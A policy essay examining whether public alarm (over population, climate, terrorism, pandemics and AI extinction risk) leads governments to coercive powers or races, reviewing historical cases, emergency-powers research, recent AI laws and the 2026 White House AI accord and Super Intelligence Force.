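Mao's successors wanted income per person to grow faster, and considered a one-child limit as early as 1978. The missile scientist Song Jian then gave them a scientific argument for one. *Missile Science, Population Science* (Greenhalgh 2005) describes how Song adapted the work of the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* had warned of worldwide collapse. In his highest projection, China's population would reach 4 billion by 2080 if women continued to have three children each.

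A simple calculation gives about the same answer. A population replaces itself when women have about 2.1 children each, so with three, each generation is 3 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 1.43 times as large as the last. A century contains about four generations, and 1.43⁴ ≈ 4.2, so roughly 1 billion people would become about 4 billion. The assumption of three children per woman was weak, because Chinese women were already having fewer than that when Song presented his figures.

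His group claimed China should aim for 700 million people or fewer, which would require women to have little more than one child on average. In 1980 the leadership adopted a one-child limit for most families. In 1983 doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, yet the birth rate did not fall steadily again until the end of the decade.

*Just One Child* (Greenhalgh, 2008) argues that a handful of aerospace engineers, led by Song Jian, took over China's population policy. Other scholars think this gives Song too much credit. Doctors carried out 30.6 million birth-control operations in 1979, before the one-child policy began, so the state was already using coercion on a large scale. Song's warnings probably made the policy stricter and brought it forward, but he did not have to persuade the party to control births by force.

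Similar fears had milder results elsewhere. In the United States, where Ehrlich was a television celebrity, Congress voted money for contraception in 1970 but never limited births. Some publicly funded clinics did sterilise poor women without proper consent, and a federal court restricted the practice in 1974. The same alarm led to very different policies, which suggests that the state's power over its citizens mattered more than how frightened people were.

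Alarm about population growth still had some effect. The economist Amartya Sen, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1994, complained that the image of a "bomb" made people look for emergency solutions and treat parents as a danger that needed discipline. He pointed instead to Kerala, where women were well educated and fertility had fallen without compulsion, and faster than in China, since 1979.

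### Authoritarian answers to climate change

Some environmental thinkers have openly argued for authoritarian government. In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), the economist Robert Heilbroner reluctantly predicted that only authoritarian governments could impose the sacrifices that scarcity would require. The political scientist William Ophuls compared society to a ship on a dangerous voyage, whose passengers have good reason to leave command to the few who know how to sail. Both wrote about shortages and pollution in general, before climate change became the main concern. No government took up their proposals.

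Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, argues that a government has "foundational" legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, and "contingent" legitimacy if it uses power in ways they can accept, which today usually means respecting rights and democracy. A government can usually do both, but in an emergency it may have to choose. Mittiga thinks safety should then come first, as many people accepted in wartime and during COVID-19. He concludes that legitimacy may require authoritarian power if climate change threatens basic safety and democratic limits prevent an adequate response. He presents this as a warning to act before such a choice arises.

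The libertarian foundation FEE replied in *'Authoritarianism' May Be Necessary to Fight Climate Change, Cambridge Study Argues* (2022) that no threat to humanity requires authoritarianism. Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace argued in the Journal of Democracy (2025) that democracies are better equipped to deal with climate change. Hafner-Burton and colleagues agreed in *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) that authoritarianism is no answer, but noted that fossil-fuel interests can capture both democratic and authoritarian governments. The left-wing ZNetwork's *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* blamed weak climate policies on too little democracy.

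The doubts about effectiveness are the most damaging, because Mittiga argues that authoritarian power can be legitimate only if it works and nothing milder would. China makes most of the world's solar panels but also emits more carbon dioxide than any other country. In 2010 officials in one Chinese county cut off electricity to homes and a hospital to meet an energy-saving target, much as Indian officials had pursued their sterilisation targets. Mittiga partly relies on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, for whom he raises the problem of who decides that safety is at stake. The problem also applies to Mittiga's own argument, because a ruler who made that decision alone could use the argument to justify almost anything.

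Campaigners have persuaded more than 2,000 national and local authorities to declare a "climate emergency". Britain's House of Commons did so on 1 May 2019, and the European Parliament followed that November. Nearly all of these declarations were political statements that suspended no rights and gave ministers no new powers. In June 2019 Britain tightened its 2050 emissions target from an 80 per cent cut to net zero, but ministers used an ordinary procedure under a 2008 law, which required Parliament's approval.

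Governments have used exceptional powers against the campaigners themselves. In November 2015 France put 24 climate activists under house arrest before a UN conference in Paris, using a state of emergency it had declared after terrorist attacks. In 2024 a British judge jailed five activists for four to five years for planning to block a motorway, though an appeal court later shortened the sentences.

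### How the Montreal Protocol worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that without controls, the damage could kill more than 3 million Americans born before 2075. Manufacturers called the theory unproven, but the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

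Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments later agreed to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poor ones. Poor countries also received money to convert their factories. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so joining soon cost less than staying out. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

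Enforcing the ban on CFCs mostly required customs officers and air samples. American courts jailed some smugglers in the 1990s. Scientists later found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen after 2012, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese inspectors acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. People could keep their old refrigerators, and police did not search homes for them.

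A change of mind in the chemical industry helped the ozone treaty. DuPont, the largest producer, fought regulation for years, but by 1986 it supported international limits and expected to sell substitutes once regulation had created a market for them. Some of those substitutes turned out to heat the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them too. Still, the treaty is the clearest case here of alarm leading to strict worldwide limits without repression.

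### Surveillance after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, the main alarm about terrorism came from the American government itself. Congress passed the Patriot Act in six weeks, and only one senator voted against it. To reassure doubters, Congress made 16 of the new surveillance provisions expire at the end of 2005. Such sunset clauses force legislators to vote again, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent.

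Luke Kemp told the magazine Spear's that "exceptional powers become ordinary very quickly." His example was Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. Congress stopped funding it in 2003 after a public outcry. Kemp says that the National Security Agency (NSA) revived much of it as PRISM, a programme that collects emails and other messages from internet companies. That link is loose. The NSA took over some of the project's research, but PRISM began separately in 2007 under a new law. Kemp's larger point is sound, because secret surveillance kept growing after Congress believed it had set a limit.

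The NSA also collected records of most Americans' phone calls, showing who had called whom and for how long. From 2006 it relied on a section of the Patriot Act that let investigators demand business records "relevant" to an inquiry. A secret court, which heard only the government's side, accepted that every call record in the country could be relevant. Analysts could follow a suspect's contacts for three steps. If each person had 75 new contacts, one suspect would lead to about 430,000 phone numbers (75 + 75² + 75³).

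Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, revealed the phone programme and PRISM to journalists in June 2013. In January 2014 an official oversight board reported finding no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the Patriot Act had never authorised the phone programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection weeks later. PRISM continued, and Congress renewed the law that authorises it in 2018 and 2024.

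This history supports the pretext claim, because officials used a broad fear to obtain powers and then secretly stretched them. But courts and elections eventually reversed part of the expansion, once judges and voters knew what the government was doing.

### Why some campaigns led to coercion

The ozone and population campaigns differed most in how many people their rules had to reach. A few dozen factories made nearly all the world's CFCs, whereas a limit on births applies to every couple, and officials can enforce it only by controlling people's bodies. Surveillance reached almost as many people, though it did most of them far less harm. Climate policy falls in between. Most of its rules bind power stations and carmakers, but a fuel tax affects every driver, and in 2018 protesters forced France to abandon a planned increase.

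Working courts and elections limited the damage, though often late. India's forced sterilisations ended within two years because voters removed the government, while China's one-child limit lasted 35 years. Secrecy weakens this protection, as it did with American surveillance, because voters cannot punish a government for a programme they have never heard of.

Substitutes mattered too, but only if governments were willing to use them. Refrigerator makers could buy other chemicals. The India Forum's *Planning the Family, Planning the Nation* explains that Indian women had hardly any access to non-surgical contraceptives, so sterilisation became the default. Officials could also have responded to overpopulation with education, health care and better harvests, but they were frightened and thought these would take too long. Four campaigns are too few to show which condition matters most, especially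 as the ozone treaty had all three and China's policy had almost none.

A limit on the largest AI training runs would restrict a few chip makers and data-centre owners, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted a few chemical companies. Bans on research or on small clusters would lack this advantage because they would affect far more people. Courts and voters, where they have any power, could stop abuses only if the rules and inspections were public. Existing AI and specialised systems could provide some of the benefits expected from superintelligence in medicine and business, but a government that expects superintelligence to decide the next war will not accept them as substitutes.

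## Does fear make citizens and governments more authoritarian?

Researchers have looked for patterns that hold beyond a few campaigns by comparing hundreds of states of emergency, in which a government may use powers it normally lacks. They have also asked hundreds of thousands of people which freedoms they would give up in a crisis.

### States of emergency and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. It measured democracy using data from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which collects the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts.

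That figure is relative, and the absolute risk is much smaller than it suggests. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) reports 54 cases in about 40 years in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. Sixty countries over 43 years had at most 2,580 years of democratic government in total, so a decline began in roughly 2 per cent of those years, or somewhat more, since many of the countries were democracies for only part of the period.

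If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in any given year without an emergency, the chance would be 3.5 per cent during one (2 × 1.75). Over five years, the chance of a decline starting would be about 16 per cent if the emergency lasted throughout, compared with about 10 per cent without it.

When a decline in democracy coincided with an emergency, the democracy eventually collapsed in 86 per cent of cases. The researchers' main example is Turkey, where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups.

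The 75 per cent estimate is not very stable. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), gave 59 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years, so the increase presumably came from changes in method. It also compared emergencies to a fever, since they may be a symptom of a democracy's problems as well as something that makes those problems worse.

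### Leaders who want an emergency

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, claiming that "anti-state forces" threatened the country. There was no war or disaster. He had been fighting over the budget with a parliament that the opposition controlled. Lawmakers climbed fences to get into the parliament building and voted 190 to 0 against martial law, and he lifted it within hours. He lost his office the following April.

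Yoon wanted more power before he declared the emergency. This reverse causation makes the 75 per cent figure hard to interpret. Lührmann and Rooney adjusted for economic development, inequality and other influences on democracy, but nobody can measure how badly a leader wants to stay in power. The invented figures below cover 1,000 years of democratic government in which emergencies do no harm.

| | State of emergency | No emergency |
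|---|---|---|
| Leaders set on keeping power (10% yearly chance of decline) | 50 years, 5 declines | 50 years, 5 declines |
| Other leaders (1% yearly chance of decline) | 200 years, 2 declines | 700 years, 7 declines |
| All leaders | 250 years, 7 declines (2.8%) | 750 years, 12 declines (1.6%) |

Democratic decline is 75 per cent more common under a state of emergency (2.8 ÷ 1.6), but this may be partly because leaders who were going to damage democracy anyway declare emergencies more often. Emergencies probably do make decline more likely, since Erdoğan could hardly have dismissed so many people so quickly under ordinary law, but the effect could easily be smaller than 75 per cent.

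The crisis behind an emergency can also damage democracy by itself. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism might do this: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state, and a populist style of politics. It tentatively gives more weight to the last two, and warns that little solid evidence supports any link between terrorism and democratic decline.

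Studies that count declared emergencies also miss governments that use emergency methods without declaring one. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a stream of presidential orders in India under Narendra Modi that amounted to undeclared rule by decree. It compares India with Hungary, South Korea, Turkey and Venezuela. Democracy was in trouble in all five countries, so the comparison can show how leaders use emergencies but not how often emergencies lead to democratic decline.

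Natural disasters offer a cleaner test because leaders can't cause them, though they can still exploit them. In 1930 a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic soon after Rafael Trujillo became president. He used it as a pretext to seize bank accounts and impose martial law, and his rule lasted for decades (Bjørnskov and Voigt, *State of Emergency*, 2024).

Economists have compared what happened after disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. In disasters that affected similar numbers of people, more died where the constitution gave the executive larger emergency powers. In the worst disasters, governments with larger powers also violated people's physical security more, for instance through torture or political imprisonment. However, the results were similar whether or not a government had declared an emergency, so countries whose constitutions grant larger powers may simply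 have other weaknesses that lead to more deaths.

### Powers taken during COVID-19

In early May 2020, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency, according to *State of Emergency*. This looks like the "stomp reflex". *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), from CSER, the Cambridge research centre on existential risk, reports Luke Kemp's view that politicians were again reaching for more power.

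Governments had good reason to act fast in the pandemic, so taking emergency powers was not necessarily an abuse. A better test is how often governments break their own rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations from before the pandemic and judged 115 of them (13 per cent) unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its emergency powers or extended it past the constitutional limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies did. Unlawful emergencies were also more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, which fits the idea that many leaders declare them to deal with opponents.

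The pattern changed during the pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) finds that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies than in autocracies. This is evidence against the view that democratic institutions are enough to keep frightened governments within the law. The risk was also higher in countries with a stronger rule of law and in those whose constitutions allowed governments to do more in an emergency.

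An unlawful emergency is not always a power grab. In July 2021 Spain's Constitutional Court ruled by six votes to five that the government had used the wrong kind of emergency declaration to confine people to their homes. Spain remained a democracy, and its judges could overrule the government. An autocrat whose constitution lets him rule by decree has fewer rules to break, and if he controls the courts, they won't rule against him when he breaks one.

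It is harder to establish whether governments gave the powers back. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) measured how quickly countries regained their earlier civil liberties and quality of institutions after 850 emergencies. A "fair share" did so very rapidly, but recovery took longer where an emergency gave the executive much more power. The emergencies were of every kind, so we can't tell from them how many pandemic powers survived.

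Countries differed widely in how they limited emergency powers during the pandemic. New Zealand's national emergency had to be renewed every seven days and lapsed after seven weeks, though a new law kept some restrictions in force. Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree in March 2020 with no end date. That arrangement ended in June, but he declared a second pandemic emergency in November. In May 2022, a few days before that emergency ended, he declared another because of the war in Ukraine.

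Kemp is therefore right that leaders often seek more power, but the evidence that they usually keep it is weaker. About half the world's governments fought the same virus without declaring an emergency, so declaring one does not look like a reflex. *State of Emergency* finds that governments use executive decrees and emergency declarations as substitutes, so some of those that declared no emergency will have relied on decrees instead.

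### What frightened citizens will accept

In their 1997 paper "Perceived Threat and Authoritarianism", the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Karen Stenner analyzed a 1992 survey of American voters. To measure authoritarian leanings without asking about politics, they used people's views on whether children should be obedient or independent. People who valued obedience were more intolerant and punitive when they thought society was in danger, but feeling threatened did not by itself go with authoritarian attitudes. On this account, an alarming message would make people who already leaned authoritarian more intolerant and punitive, without making the whole country more authoritarian.

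Later work has challenged this. Marc Hetherington and Elizabeth Suhay found in 2011 that Americans with authoritarian leanings supported harsh measures against terrorism whether or not they were afraid. Fear changed the views of everyone else, which is more worrying for a democracy. In 2021, Mark Brandt and colleagues compared more than 50 countries and found that the link between threat and political attitudes depended on the kind of threat and on the country. All three studies also face a reverse causation problem, because people with authoritarian views may see more threats.

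*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) used the pandemic as a stronger test, with about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. Early in the pandemic, 77 per cent of respondents were willing to sacrifice their own rights and freedoms to protect the health of society, ranging from 42 per cent in Japan to 83 per cent in China. People answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and anything above 5 counted as willing, which is a fairly low bar. Poorer and less educated people were less willing than others in every country, and Black Americans were less willing than white Americans.

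To find out whether worry caused this willingness, Alsan and colleagues first used the weekly death rate in each respondent's region, while allowing for lockdowns and other policies. When deaths rose, people worried more about their health and hospitals. An increase in worry of one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average person to one more worried than five in six others, had these effects:

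| People willing to | Increase |
|---|---|
| Sacrifice their own rights and freedoms | 10.5 percentage points |
| Relax privacy protections | 12.9 percentage points |
| Let the government control the media | 17.4 percentage points |

In an experiment, half the participants, chosen at random, saw photographs of overwhelmed hospitals and an explanation of how an epidemic grows exponentially. The resulting worry raised their willingness to sacrifice rights by 16 points and their support for relaxing democratic rights and procedures by 13.8 points. On average, people in the comparison group would accept the government tracking everyone's phone if it saved at least 55 of every 100 people who would otherwise die. Greater worry lowered that threshold by 14.

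These figures estimate the effect of the added worry, so the effect of just seeing the screens could be much smaller. The screens also explained how social distancing could keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, so some participants may have accepted restrictions because they now thought restrictions worked, not because they were more frightened. The experiment measured attitudes immediately afterwards. However, the survey answers matched choices about donations and petitions in a separate test, so they were not just talk. An earlier version of the study found that the link between perceived risk and willingness to give up liberties stayed fairly constant as the pandemic went on.

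Alsan and colleagues interpret their results with a simple model. A person gives up a liberty when the risk they perceive exceeds their threshold for that liberty. A frightening message can raise perceived risk for millions of people but change few answers if most of them remain below their thresholds. In April 2020 people could see the danger from COVID-19 on the news every evening, and the restrictions were expected to reduce it within weeks. Few people have yet experienced the danger from superintelligence that way, so a warning about it may move them less, though a deadly AI accident could quickly change that.

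### Do warnings about AI have the same effect?

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that people who warn of extinction push for centralised control and narrow the range of policies that governments consider. They compared three texts: one from MIRI, one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes restrictions, and one from a research institute that concentrates on AI's present harms. One text per camp can show what a writer wants, and MIRI does want strong international control, but it can't show what readers come to believe.

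Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran online experiments in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, and others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The sample was 10,800 people, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which concerned them more than catastrophe throughout.

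The experiments count against Lennard's complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction, at least for the public, though executives and legislators might still be distracted. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes making the suitably modest claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured what people worry about, but not what they would let a government do about it.

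Extinction warnings may not frighten people enough to matter. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that these warnings have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. People worry more about nearer dangers, such as losing a job or harm to mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they know the subject well but also have messages to promote. If they are right, a politician seeking a pretext for authoritarian measures would find unemployment more effective than extinction. But explaining exponential growth was part of what made people more anxious in the COVID-19 experiment, and AI campaigners could learn to do the same.

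None of these AI studies answers the question that matters most here, which is whether a warning about AI makes people readier to accept surveillance, emergency powers or war. An experiment could. Researchers would randomly give people one of four short texts: a neutral description of AI, a warning about extinction, a report on present harms, or a claim that a rival country is about to win the AI race. Everyone would then say whether they supported each of five measures:

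- a law that makes AI companies disclose their safety tests
- a treaty that limits AI and lets foreign inspectors into data centres
- police monitoring of AI researchers
- letting the president restrict AI without Congress or the courts
- bombing a foreign data centre

If the extinction warning raised support for only the first two measures, citizens would be responding much as most advocates hope. The pretext claim would look stronger if support also rose for the third and fourth. The text about a rival is needed because fear of the Soviet Union led to harsher policies than fear of the bomb did, and fear of China may likewise lead to harsher policies than fear of AI.

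The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 30 per cent of people who read the neutral text would let the president bypass Congress and the courts, and the warning raises this to 33 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,800 people,

or some 15,000 in all. Researchers should also question the same people again a month later, since one frightening text may wear off in days while a real campaign repeats its message for years. A second sample, of legislators and their staff, would be smaller and much harder to recruit. It would be worth the trouble, because South Korea's president declared martial law without waiting for the public to be afraid.

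## Have the warnings so far brought restraint, new state powers or a race?

During nearly four years of loud public warnings about AI, governments have passed several laws and created task forces, and the United States and China have begun talks. No experiment has tested what effect the warnings had.

### What the new laws let officials do

The main laws deal with companies that train or sell very large models.

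| Law or bill | Whom it covers | What officials can do | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who puts such a model on the European market | Demand documents, test the model, have it withdrawn | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Receive safety plans and incident reports, and sue | $1 million per violation |
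| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers of similar models | Receive incident reports within 72 hours, and sue | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Developers who volunteer | License private bodies to certify models, which gives developers some protection in court | None |

Illinois's SB 315 is also a transparency measure.

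The European rules could in principle apply to a private person, but almost nobody could afford the training that would bring them under the rules. The strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, which would take an H100 working at 40 per cent of its capacity about 7 million hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million. Lighter duties, mainly documentation, begin at around 10²³ operations, which would cost $140,000, so they could affect a small company but would be unlikely to affect a hobbyist. None of the four measures in the table makes it a crime to study or use AI, or lets police read anyone's messages. SB 53 mentions individuals mostly to protect employees who report dangers.

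The governors of California and New York rejected the strongest provisions of AI-safety bills. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has neither requirement. New York's legislature voted in 2025 to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, but Governor Kathy Hochul had the bill rewritten to resemble California's law, without the ban.

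The EU law also limits what governments may do with AI. It bans social scoring and the indiscriminate collection of face images from the internet, and lets police use live facial recognition in public only for certain serious purposes. However, it exempts uses for national security, where abuse would be hardest to detect.

Warnings about extinction only partly explain the European law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, mainly out of concern for safety and fundamental rights, and legislators agreed on the rules for the most powerful models in 2023. SB 53 and the RAISE Act resulted more clearly from the warnings, because both are about catastrophes.

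President Biden made the boldest American use of state power in October 2023, seven months after the open letter calling for a pause. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. Congress had never voted to apply the law to AI safety, so this is an example of a president using a security law in response to alarm. But he used it only to get information from a few companies, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

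### The White House Accord

Trump preferred a voluntary agreement, and on 29 September 2026 he signed one with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the main steps: each company will set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it. The text leaves open turning these steps into law later. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees the accord as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

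The companies have since accepted some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

These are modest restraints. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, as Enron did before it collapsed in 2001, and nobody can fine a company that misses a deadline. The accord also gives the state hardly any formal power. But under a voluntary deal, a president who hands out defence contracts and export licences can still put pressure on a company without a written rule, and that informal pressure is harder to challenge in court than a statute.

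### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees America's spy agencies. Trump has told federal officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name covers ordinary AI as well as the far more capable systems that worry advocates.

The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the vice president and the defence secretary, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so its report is due about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal's account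 of the charter, says the Force will leave managing risks mainly to industry. The Force will review how companies and agencies report hacks and other incidents, and suggest how the government could respond better "under existing authorities". The White House can extend the Force or hand its work to a permanent agency.

So far the Force is a committee that writes a report, but having an intelligence chief lead it raises a good privacy objection. Reports of AI incidents may contain users' conversations, and if the Force recommends sending these reports to the government, intelligence agencies could end up reading them. The Force's limit to existing powers is only partly reassuring, because the National Security Agency collected phone records in bulk by stretching an existing law. Clayton's background is a reason to worry less. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he chaired the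 Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, and he expects controls on AI to develop through dialogue, as they have in other industries.

Trump's announcement put competition with China ahead of fear of catastrophe as the reason for the Force, which is to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would help the country deal with the other risks. In an interview published the day before the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, another member of the Force, called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. His dismissal of the warnings makes it unlikely that officials are using fear of extinction as a pretext.

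Two other agencies have followed the president's lead. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, says it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, including cases against individuals who use it for fraud or other unlawful conduct. This part of the federal response affects private people most directly, but it applies existing laws. The new body also takes over the work of an earlier task force, which Trump had ordered in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, so part of its job is to remove restraints on AI companies.

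The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. The office's head wants "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), but its programmes have not changed. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude.

The most sweeping restriction Trump has announced is on companies that want to build data centres abroad. He said on 20 November that he would not allow it, and promised penalties. His aim is to have the data centres built in the United States, which is unrelated to warnings that AI could cause extinction.

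### Did the warnings start the race?

The claim that warnings fed a race is most convincing as a history of the AI companies. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), an essay in Palladium magazine, argues that people who warned that superintelligence was achievable and immensely powerful inspired others to build it. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, met its founder at an event run by Yudkowsky's institute, to which Thiel was a donor. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. A charity closely tied to the safety movement directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, again in the name of safety.

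Sam Altman, another of OpenAI's founders, confirmed part of this in February 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start openai". Emails released in a lawsuit show the reasoning. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Fear of tyranny also helped to start the race. In 2017 Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship", meaning rule by whoever controlled the first artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities across the board.

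It is harder to say how much sooner powerful AI arrived because of the warnings. The experiment that convinced most researchers to use neural networks came from the University of Toronto in 2012, and Google engineers published the transformer in 2017. Companies had plenty of commercial reasons to exploit both. But Google was slow to release a chatbot until OpenAI's ChatGPT became very popular at the end of 2022. Through OpenAI, the warnings may have brought the commercial race forward by a few years, though this can't be tested.

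The founders also concluded that careful people should build the technology before careless people did, a view most advocates now reject. The history of OpenAI is strong evidence that frightening people about a technology can make them want to own it, but weaker evidence about what happens when the warning comes with a request for a law.

Landau-Taylor expects the same result from governments. If officials become convinced that AI is too powerful to leave to private companies, he writes, they will take over the research, probably through the military, rather than regulate it to a halt. He reports that in 2013 he raised the danger of an arms race with leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI at the time. He says they agreed that their campaign might well speed up AI, but gave no argument that the benefits would outweigh this harm. He admits that he had pictured a contest with foreign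 projects, while what followed was mainly American companies competing for profit.

The people he criticises have several possible replies. He assumes that they want to buy time for governments to become wiser, and doubts that governments will. But many want the time for research on how to control AI, and that research can accumulate even while politics gets worse. Many policy groups do not seek a slowdown and instead work on disclosure, safety research or the groundwork for treaties. A worried government could also multiply spending on safety many times over because so little is spent now, whereas companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI development.

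None of this answers his point about the military, and some advocates stayed away from Washington for years because they feared the same thing. But his claim that the American government always responds this way is too strong. It developed biological weapons for a quarter of a century, but in 1969 President Nixon renounced them without waiting for a treaty. And in the nearly two years since the essay appeared, the government has not taken over AI research from the companies, and the Force intends to leave them in charge of most of the risks.

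### Other reasons to race

Governments were competing over AI before the warnings of 2023. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone footage, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and gave China's military modernisation as a main reason.

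Chinese officials were alarmed when the computer program AlphaGo beat the best human players of Go. People worried about superintelligence had helped fund DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, so the warnings may have had some indirect influence even here. But generals wanted better targeting and politicians wanted economic growth, and neither goal depended on believing that AI could cause extinction. At the signing of the accord, Trump praised the "unbelievable growth" he expected from AI.

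Believers in superintelligence have also argued openly for a race. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought it plausible that AI would match human researchers by 2027 and could then automate its own improvement, producing superintelligence within a year or so. He argued that a lead of even a few months might give a country an overwhelming military advantage, and that the companies' security was so poor that China could steal their work. He predicted that the American government would take charge of a project comparable to the one that built the atomic bomb, and he wanted the United States and its allies to win the race.

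He argued for winning partly on safety grounds. With a two-year lead, he reasoned, the United States could spend some of that time making its systems safe, while a two-month lead would leave no room for caution. He later gained a financial stake in AI by founding an investment fund that bets on it.

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a similar proposal. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, which Congress has not created. It is hard to tell how much Aschenbrenner influenced the commission, since its job is already to look for threats from China. But his essays show that a person can believe the warnings and still want to race.

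### Is a race the rational choice?

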